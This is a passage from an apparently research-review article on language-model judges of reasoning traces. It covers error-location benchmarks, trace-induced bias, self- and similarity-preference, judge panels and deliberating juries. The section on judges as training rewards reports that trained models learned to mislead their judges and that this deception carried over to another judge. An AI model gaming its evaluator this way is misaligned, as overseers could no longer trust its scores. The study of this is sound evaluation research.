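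Errors are even harder to locate in longer traces. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests judges on the actions of agents that use tools. On the longest quarter of its traces, accuracy in judging individual steps fell by 4 to 13 points, depending on the model, while accuracy in finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points.

Location scores also need a baseline. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of traces from AI agents doing scientific work, 68.1% of first errors occur at the first step, so a judge could score 68.1% by always naming that step, without reading the trace. On *C2-Faith*, o4-mini scores about the same, but guessing would do much worse there because the errors are spread across the middle of each solution. In a 13-step solution there are eight possible positions, so a random guess among them would be right about one time in eight.

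### Missing steps

For the third task, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to score coverage on Emmons and colleagues' scale from 0 to 4, where a 3 means that most of the relevant steps are present. The mean scores were:

| Middle steps deleted | Reference score | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
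| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

In a 13-step solution, the 70% level removes six steps and leaves seven. The judges still gave such solutions a score of about 3 on average. They were also poor at telling which solutions had lost more steps. The rank correlation between their scores and the reference scores never exceeded 0.33.

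GPT-4.1, which is also one of the judges, produced the reference scores. For this it was given the original solution and a list of the deleted steps, information the judges did not have. This should make the reference more reliable, but if GPT-4.1 misjudges which steps are important, the reference will be wrong in the same way. Mittal and Arike point out that o4-mini's average was closer to the reference than GPT-4.1's own at every level, so the reference doesn't obviously favour the model that produced it. That doesn't show that the reference is right, and no human scored the solutions.

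The size of the overestimate, up to 1.2 points, therefore depends on GPT-4.1's judgment. A weaker finding that doesn't depend on it is that every judge's average fell by less than a point between the 10% and 70% levels, even though the number of steps missing from a 13-step solution rose from one to six. Some of the deleted steps may have been easy for a reader to fill in, in which case a high score would be reasonable.

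### Errors that models make by themselves

ProcessBench, which Chujie Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether a judge can find the first error in a model's solution, using human labels as the reference. Its problems range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, and recent judges do well on the easier ones. Before using a judge in an experiment, *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) checked it on 200 items from the two easier parts of the benchmark. The judge identified the exact step of the first error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and passed 97 of 100 sound ones.

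The results are very different on harder problems. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and marked 780 of them incorrect. They also rejected any step that depended on an earlier mistake or used a result without enough justification.

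Pandit and colleagues summarise each judge with a balanced F1 score:

balanced F1 = 2ds / (d + s)

Here d is the detection rate and s is the share of sound items that the judge passes. A judge that passes everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 50. In the location task, d counts only the flawed solutions in which the judge correctly locates the error.

| Judge | Is the solution flawed? | Where is the first error? |
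|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 81.7 | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 21.3 |

The gap between detecting and locating an error also appears with natural errors, and the prompt accounts for part of it. When Pandit and colleagues had the judge label every step and took the first "incorrect" label as its answer, GPT-5's score rose to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 62.8, but several weaker judges did worse.

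GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were tested on both benchmarks. They mostly missed flaws in the olympiad solutions, but on whole chains in *C2-Faith* they mostly erred by flagging sound reasoning. The averages that Pandit and colleagues report imply that GPT-4.1 flagged only about 20% of the flawed olympiad solutions and 2% of the sound ones, while o4-mini flagged about 70% and 2%. On *C2-Faith*, GPT-4.1 flagged 89% of the flawed chains and 55% of the sound ones, and o4-mini flagged 94% and 40%. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, prompt and type of error, so the cause of the difference is unclear. But a judge's error rates on one set of traces can't be assumed to hold on another, which matters to anyone who uses them to correct a published rate.

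Newer judges still make mistakes on *Hard2Verify*. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked judges to find every faulty step, not just the first. With Pandit and colleagues' prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8. With a more detailed prompt that also asked for the severity of each error, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 69.5. Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed 37.5% of the faulty ones. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores are not an upper limit.

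Most solutions in these tests are fairly tidy. Those in *Hard2Verify* are exam-style proofs that average about nine steps, whereas a reasoning model's trace can contain hundreds of steps, with false starts and corrections. On DeltaBench, which contains long traces from science, coding and general reasoning, Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 scored only 58.4.

Long traces also raise the question of which errors should count. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which earlier steps each step relied on and found that 79.6% of errors had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. A judge told to flag any error would mark many such traces as flawed even when the argument that led to the answer was sound. (The reverse also happens: a step that looks ordinary can determine the answer.)

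### When the judge can see the reasoning

Some researchers show the judge a trace even though they only want to know whether the answer is right. The trace could help by exposing a mistake, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* by having ten judges assess the same answers with and without the trace. They used 500 questions from each of four sets, two on general knowledge and two on mathematics. The judge replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, and "certain" counted as a pass.

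On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. The pass rates, and the shares of wrong and correct answers behind them, were:

| Judge | All answers passed: without trace → with trace | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers not passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% → 93.2% | 77% → 92% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
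| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

With the trace, the small models accepted wrong answers much more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 caught more wrong answers, but they also withheld a pass from many more correct ones. The trace improved Claude's overall accuracy mainly because most of the answers were wrong.

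Tu and colleagues conclude that weak judges are easily misled and strong ones are more selective, but this depends on which model wrote the reasoning trace. Seeing the trace raised the share of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers that GPT-4o passed from 17% to 87%, and the share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed from 12% to 63%. They suspect that DeepSeek's traces are plausible enough to mislead any judge. Even with traces from Qwen3-14B, a modest open model, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 45.2% to 51.8%.

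Accuracy alone can hide the effect when most answers are correct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. When the same model judged these answers, seeing the traces raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but also raised the share of wrong answers it passed from 40% to 87%. With the traces, it passed 99% of all answers. On a balanced set of 70 correct and 70 incorrect answers to harder mathematics problems, seeing the traces lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

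To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of each trace, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answers did not change, but Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. Making the inserted sentences false had less effect than adding them, with Qwen3-8B's rate falling further to 47.6% and GPT-4o's rising slightly to 23.4%. When the true sentences were placed at the end of the trace instead, Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell by only 5 points. The judges seem to have reacted largely to whether the trace read smoothly, especially at the beginning.

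The judges had to answer immediately, without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to sway. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen3 models choose the better of two responses. On the reasoning items, the 4-billion-parameter model was right 77.1% of the time when it answered immediately and 96.1% when it reasoned first. The study did not test whether reasoning first also makes a judge harder to sway with a persuasive trace.

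### Problems the judge can't solve

A judge that doesn't know the answer to a problem may adopt the one it is grading. Zheng and colleagues saw this with GPT-4 in 2023. Even when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it often made exactly the same mistake as the answer it was grading. They therefore had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call, without seeing that answer, and then gave it its own solution as a reference for grading. This prevented most of its grading failures. Because GPT-4 wrote the reference itself, many of the original failures must have come from seeing the wrong answer rather than from a lack of ability.

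Other failures do look like a lack of ability. Pandit and colleagues' ranking of judges roughly matched how well the models solve hard mathematics problems, and the weakest judges marked nearly every step as correct. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need some minimum level of solving ability. The evidence is only a correlation, and models that are better at mathematics are usually also better at following long instructions.

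Tu and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably, because judging the reasoning means checking many more claims. They did not test this, and it doesn't hold for every error. A judge can see that cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid without solving the problem that the fraction came from. A missing case in a proof is much harder to notice, because the judge has to know which cases there are. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4 omitted a case from an olympiad proof, and the open-weight judge Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

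Pandit and colleagues also offer evidence that checking is easier than solving. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged their own solutions, and the share of steps they judged correctly was usually higher than the share they had written correctly. But a judge can match the solving rate without checking anything. If 60% of the steps in a solution are correct, a judge that approves every step judges 60% of them correctly. To exceed that rate, it only has to reject more incorrect steps than correct ones.

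More computation helps judges that already have some ability. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its score for labelling individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6.

### Reference solutions and other evidence

If the judge can't solve the problem, a researcher can give it a solution. Jayarao and colleagues gave their judges a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the judges gave a verdict without reasoning beforehand, the reference raised accuracy on the reasoning items from 77.1% to 85.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 65.8% to 74.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed near the 50% that guessing would give, apparently because it couldn't use the reference. For all three models, reasoning before the verdict helped more than the reference did.

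*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with different ones and found that judges often failed to grade by the reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Ignoring a false reference could be useful in practice, since answer keys contain mistakes, but a judge that learned something false in training might ignore a correct reference in the same way.

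The evidence a judge needs depends on the task. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that said its documents did not contain the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the documents, it found the price range in the first one. Across a larger set of such cases, access to the source raised judges' balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of sound items passed) from 57–59% to 78–80%. With the source, the cheapest of the three judges did better than the most expensive did without it, at less than a tenth of the price.

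Kumar and colleagues work for Hosho, the company that ran these experiments, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the targets they had set in advance. Still, the house example shows that a judge can't detect a contradiction with a source document it hasn't seen.

A reference answer helped the judge on questions with a single correct answer, but it was a poor substitute for the source when many answers were acceptable. On news summaries, it did no better than giving the judge no extra material, and adding a correct reference summary to the source article removed most of the precision gained from the article. Long proofs may have the same problem, since a judge could penalise a valid solution for taking a different route from the reference, but Kumar and colleagues did not test proofs.

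*LinAlg-Bench* (2026) decides when its judge needs a reference answer by testing whether the judge can solve the problems itself. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro, has to find the first wrong value in failed solutions to linear algebra problems. The paper checked the judge's own solutions against a computer algebra system and found errors only on eigenvalue problems. The judge therefore receives the certified answer for eigenvalue problems, and solves every other type from scratch before it reads the failed solution.

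## Do judges favour models like themselves, and do panels help?

The error rates in the last section are averages over traces from several models. A judge with a tolerable average can still distort a comparison if it is more lenient towards some evaluated models than others. Researchers have looked for three kinds of leniency:

- Self-preference: the judge overrates text that it wrote itself.
- Family preference: the judge overrates text from other models by the same developer.
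- Similarity bias: the judge overrates any model that tends to make the same mistakes as the judge, whoever developed it.

### Telling favouritism from quality

A judge that gives its own traces the highest scores may simply be right, because its traces may be the best ones. To find out, researchers need scores from an independent source, such as human experts. Here is an invented example on a scale from 1 to 10:

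| | Judge's own traces | Other models' traces |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Judge | 8.5 | 7.0 |

The judge scores its own traces 1.5 points higher than the others. The experts also score them higher, but only by 1.0, so self-preference accounts for the remaining 0.5. The judge also scores the other traces a full point higher than the experts do, which is general leniency rather than self-preference.

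Published measures differ in how they treat that leniency. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines a "DBG score" as the judge's score for its own response minus a trusted "gold" score for the same response. In the example, this is 8.5 − 7.0 = 1.5. On its own, that difference mixes self-preference with leniency. *Play Favorites* (2025) fits a regression that allows for systematic differences between judges, which would bring the estimate closer to 0.5.

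In Tu and colleagues' results, Qwen3-8B passed half of its own wrong answers when it judged them without the traces. The unrelated Llama-3.1-8B passed even more of them, so self-preference may not explain Qwen3-8B's mistakes.

The same comparison can measure family preference if the first column contains traces from other models in the judge's family and excludes the judge's own. Measuring similarity bias also requires a number for how alike two models are.

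Part of what looks like self-preference may come from labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections that models had made, which removes writing style as a clue to the author. When the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after controls for quality and severity. Labelling a selection in the prompt as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

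An evaluator should therefore not tell the judge which model wrote the text. That may not be enough for reasoning traces, because the style of the text could still affect the verdict.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Many leaderboards try to avoid self-preference by leaving the judge model out of the ranking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that is enough. The test required a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because both models are accurate.

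Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions:

c_obs = (1/|D|) Σₓ Σᵢ p₁(oᵢ) p₂(oᵢ)

Here D is the set of questions, x is one question, and p₁(oᵢ) and p₂(oᵢ) are the probabilities that the two models give to option oᵢ. The chance agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

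c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × (1/|D|) Σₓ 1/(|O(x)| − 1)

Here, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and |O(x)| is the number of options. The first term covers agreement on the correct option. The second covers agreement on a wrong one, assuming that unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.52. If they choose the same option on 76% of questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. As with kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 is the maximum.

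Goel and colleagues studied 39 models using 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro that also make sense without answer options. They used the multiple-choice version to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The models then answered the same questions in free text, and nine judges marked each answer right or wrong from their own knowledge, with no answer key.

Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

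Much of the 0.84 correlation could reflect real quality, because a more accurate model agrees with a capable judge more often and also deserves a higher score. Goel and colleagues therefore computed partial correlations, which remove whatever accuracy can predict from both the scores and the similarities, then correlate what is left. These ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges, and all were statistically significant. Squaring them gives the share of the leftover variation in scores that similarity accounts for, from about 12% for Llama-3.3-70B to 42% for Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma judges.

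The control for accuracy is imperfect because it uses multiple-choice scores, while the judges marked free-text answers. A model that is better at free text than its multiple-choice score suggests would look overrated, and this could account for some of the remaining correlation.

Goel and colleagues call the effect "affinity bias", after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. A simpler mechanism could produce the same pattern. A judge without a reference answer has to rely on its own answer, so if that answer is wrong, it will pass every model that gives the same wrong answer. If this is the main cause, giving the judge a correct reference answer should help, but hiding which model wrote a response will not.

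The study covers only final answers and models from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show how large the effect is when a current judge grades reasoning. The same effect could occur there, because a judge prone to the same mistake as the evaluated model may accept a step that relies on it. Statistical corrections to published rates would then be less reliable, because the judge's error rates would differ between evaluated models.

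### Why shared errors limit panels

An obvious remedy is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict, as Young did with three models. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make their mistakes on the same items. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time:

| How the judges err | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independently | 89.6% |
| All three fail together on 10% of items, independently on the rest | About 87% |
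| Always together | 80% |

In the independent case, the majority is right when all three judges are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). In the middle case, the other items make up 90% of the total, so each judge must be right on 8/9 of them to keep its overall accuracy at 80%. The majority is then right on 96.6% of those items.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far real judges are from independence. The nine judges came from seven developers and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main test, they read a premise and a hypothesis and decided whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. This task is close to judging whether a reasoning step is valid. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

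Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong, calculated the correlation between every pair of judges' errors, and converted the average correlation, φ̄, into an effective number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

With k = 9 judges and φ̄ = 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The middle case in the table above has a correlation of about 0.44, so that degree of shared failure is realistic.

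Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if its members had erred independently. The table includes two more sets of inference questions (SNLI and AlphaNLI) and RewardBench, which asks judges to choose the better of two responses:

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Independent judges, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
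| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member. That comparison slightly understates the value of panels, because a researcher needs labelled data to know which judge is best. On the main test, the panel scored 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5%, which is the expected score of a judge picked at random.

Unanimous verdicts were also wrong far more often than they would have been if the judges had erred independently. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test and were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges.

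Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. But ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 1.99 votes on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The average error correlation was 0.436 for two judges from the same developer and 0.389 for two from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.603. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven developers was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the full panel of nine judges. Knowing who developed each model is therefore a poor guide to which models share mistakes, and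 a leaderboard that only bars judges from grading models from their own developer can still have similarity bias.

Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. More elaborate ways of combining the votes, including weighting judges by their accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

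Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which would make independent judges harder to find over time. Kohli's study is relevant to that warning, but it doesn't replicate their work, because it doesn't test whether judges overrate models that resemble them.

### A jury that deliberates

A majority vote uses only the judges' final labels, but *Reasoning Jury*, a two-phase system from Wang and colleagues at Amazon (August 2026), also uses the judges' explanations.

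In the first phase, each juror receives the problem, the trace divided into numbered steps, and the final solution. Working alone, it lists the defects it finds. For each one it gives an explanation, the step numbers, a severity (neutral, minor, major or fatal) and supporting evidence from the trace. The prompt tells jurors to leave out any complaint vague enough to apply to a different problem.

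The second phase has two versions. In "consolidation", one model reads the problem and the trace, then checks and merges all the lists. In "deliberation", a moderator runs a debate without seeing the problem or the trace. It picks the next speaker and asks that juror to defend or concede a specific point, and the juror rereads the trace before replying. The debate ends when a full round brings no new argument, the jurors all agree, they start repeating themselves, or they reach a limit on turns. A defect enters the final verdict if a majority of jurors endorsed it, or if one juror raised it and nobody contested it.

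Wang and colleagues scored the jury against the mathematicians' step labels in *Hard2Verify*. A step counted as flagged if the jury assigned it a defect of at least minor severity. The scores below are balanced F1, and the jury scores are for deliberation:

| Jury | Best single juror | Jury |
|---|---|---|
| Five leading models, including GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| The same without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
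| Five large open-weight models | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| Five small and medium open-weight models | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| Three samples of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 82.3 |
| Three samples of Qwen3.6-27B | 60.7 | 72.5 |

Three of the four open-weight juries outscored Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone, but none beat GPT-5.4. The jury that included GPT-5.4 scored only half a point higher than GPT-5.4 alone, well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points. GPT-5.4 alone had scored slightly higher than that jury when given Pandit and colleagues' simpler prompt.

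The prompt may also exaggerate the gains of the weaker juries. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, a single gpt-oss-120b scored 74.6 at labelling steps with high reasoning effort, against 69.3 for the best of the three samples here. If the two scores are comparable, the jury improved on the best known result for that model by about 8 points rather than 13. The instruction to omit vague complaints could explain the difference, since it may lead a single juror to leave out real errors that another juror reports.

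Wang and colleagues put the jury's cost at 8% to 16% of a leading model's, but their cost table compares three samples of gpt-oss-120b only with Opus 4.6. For the 200 solutions, Opus cost $79.13, the jury with deliberation $12.35 and the jury with consolidation $6.50. The jury was cheaper entirely because of its lower price per token. With deliberation, it processed 7.6 times as many tokens as Opus and made almost eleven times as many calls, but output tokens from gpt-oss-120b cost $0.62 per million, against $25 for Opus.

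### Diversity or extra computation?

The last two rows of the jury table suggest that most of the gain doesn't depend on diversity. Three samples of one model differ only because text generation is random, yet they improved on their best member by about as much as the mixed open-weight juries did. The three samples of gpt-oss-120b also scored slightly higher than either of those juries. Diversity may still help, because Wang and colleagues did not compare mixed and uniform juries of equal ability and equal cost.

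This seems to conflict with Kohli's result that nine different judges were barely better than one. The difference probably lies in how the verdicts are combined. When a judge looks for errors in a long proof, its main failure is to overlook them, and another pass may catch what the first one missed. Suppose each pass finds 60% of the faulty steps and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, independently of the other passes:

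| Three passes combined by | Faulty steps found | Sound steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65% | 0.7% |
| Accepting any flag | 94% | 14% |

Real passes are not independent, so the gains are smaller, but Wang and colleagues' results follow this pattern. Jurors seldom flagged exactly the same step, so a majority vote found only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps and scored roughly 9 to 26 points lower than deliberation. Accepting every juror's flags gave most of the benefit. Deliberation scored higher than this pooling for four of the six juries and lower for the other two.

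So the improvement seems to come mainly from having several independent readings of the trace. The debate adds a single list without duplicates or contradictions, which is easier for a person to use. The experiment doesn't test whether the explanations on that list are correct, because it scores only the step numbers.

The gain was smaller on DeltaBench, whose traces are longer and more varied. A jury of three gpt-oss-120b samples scored 61.5 there, compared with 55.7 for the best single sample and 58.4 for Opus 4.6.

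The averages also don't show whether judges favour related models, because several judges were grading *Hard2Verify* solutions by their own predecessors. Comparing each of these judges' detection rate on its predecessors' solutions with its rate on the others would show whether it missed more of its predecessors' errors.

### A developer that rates its own model

Self-preference matters in practice when a company uses its own model to measure that model's work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

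The index uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated internal work records, including Slack messages, and put AL4's share of the work at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. It rated more than 90% of the work AL3 or above, and none AL5.

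These figures imply that most of the work is at AL3, just below the category that made the headlines. If the true shares were 19% at AL4 and 71% at AL3, and the rating model wrongly rated one in ten AL3 items as AL4, the index would be 26%. The published figures don't show that this happened, and a rating model could also err in the other direction.

The rise since February is harder to attribute to bias in the rating model. If the same method produced both figures, it can't have been crediting Claude with leadership indiscriminately, because the February figure was below 1%. Bias could still have contributed if the model had few borderline cases to assess in February and many in August. Human raters could check this by labelling a sample of records from both months without seeing the model's ratings.

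Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems so that they can monitor metrics like this one. In November, the evaluation group METR published an outside assessment of a related question. According to the news agency AP (2026), its main finding was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a measure of speed, so it doesn't confirm the 26%. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust.

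### Judges as training rewards

A judge's errors do more damage when its score is used as a training reward, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge overrates. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model can increase this reward without reasoning any better if its reasoning can't be checked mechanically.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. They treated the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. The smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training three other models to answer general user requests. gpt-oss-120b scored these models' answers separately throughout.

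With non-reasoning judges, the models in training eventually earned close to the maximum reward, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a while and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall without preventing it. With reasoning judges, both scores kept rising. A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training (Krippendorff's alpha, here on a scale where 100 is perfect) did not predict which would happen:

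| Judge supplying the reward | Agreement | Final score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, not trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

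The models trained with reasoning judges got their high scores by learning to mislead the judges, including gpt-oss-120b, rather than by giving good answers. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against misleading answers, but it still failed to detect them.

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the training but comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b. When GPT-4.1 judged the creative-writing part of the public benchmark Arena-Hard, one of the trained models, based on the small Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

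Shared errors may explain the results in the table. Only the judges that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning led to high scores from gpt-oss-120b, perhaps because they had also learned its weaknesses. Whatever misled the small judge would then mislead the large one too. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a second judge is a poor check on a reward when it resembles the judge that supplied the reward. They discovered the problem by reading the outputs, and found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 examples they inspected.

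## What does a pass-or-fail verdict leave out?

Suppose a very accurate judge reads 100 traces from each of two models but can return only "sound" or "flawed". The numbers are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that pass | 60 | 60 |
| Traces that fail | 40 | 40 |
| Failed traces where the error ruins the argument | 4 | 36 |
| Failed traces where the first error is in the opening quarter | 5 | 30 |
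| Failed traces where the error is an arithmetic slip | 33 | 6 |
| Failed traces where the model later corrected the error | 31 | 2 |
| Failed traces where the judge was at least 95% sure | 15 | 38 |

Both models have a pass rate of 60%. Model A mostly makes arithmetic slips and corrects them, so a calculator might fix most of its failed traces. Model B tends to make serious errors early and rarely detects them. Judging ten thousand more traces as pass or fail would estimate the pass rate more precisely, but it would not reveal these differences.

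### Kinds of error, and errors the model repairs

A verdict of "flawed" doesn't show what kind of error the reasoning contains or whether one error led to others. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps* (2026) separates flaws inside a step, such as a logical error or an invented fact, from flaws in the sequence, such as a missing step. The annotation rules in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) separate fresh errors from "cascading" ones, in which a step takes its premise from an earlier faulty conclusion. If a model misreads a number in step 2 and then calculates correctly with it in five later steps, the misreading is a fresh error and the five later steps are cascading ones.

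Models also repair their own errors. *ReasoningFlow* mapped how the steps in 1,260 traces depend on each other, and found that reasoning models often check a step and correct it within the next few steps. This happened 19.1 times per trace on average, compared with 6.1 checks of the final answer. The corrected steps were more likely to be right than the originals, and more likely to feed into a correct final answer. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, decided which steps were right. If a researcher fails every trace that contains a false step, a trace fails even if the model later corrects that step.

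### At most one bit

Information theory puts a limit on how much a pass-or-fail verdict can convey. If a judge passes a share p of traces, the average information in one verdict is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when half the traces pass and 0.47 bits when 90% pass. By comparison, a judge that names the first faulty step in a 13-step trace, or reports that there is none, has 14 possible replies and can convey up to log₂ 14, or 3.8 bits.

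These are upper limits. A judge that decides by coin toss still produces one bit per verdict, but that bit carries no information about the trace, and neither does a step named at random.

Processing a verdict cannot recover information about a trace's quality that the verdict left out. This follows from the data processing inequality, I(Q; f(V)) ≤ I(Q; V), where Q is the quality of the trace, V is the verdict, f(V) is anything computed from the verdict alone, and I is the information that one quantity carries about another. A researcher can still learn more about a failed trace by rereading it or giving it to another judge, because both use the trace itself.

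### The cost of splitting a scale

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem for decades, because psychologists often divide people into "high" and "low" groups on a scale such as anxiety. Under simple assumptions, they can calculate how much information this division loses.

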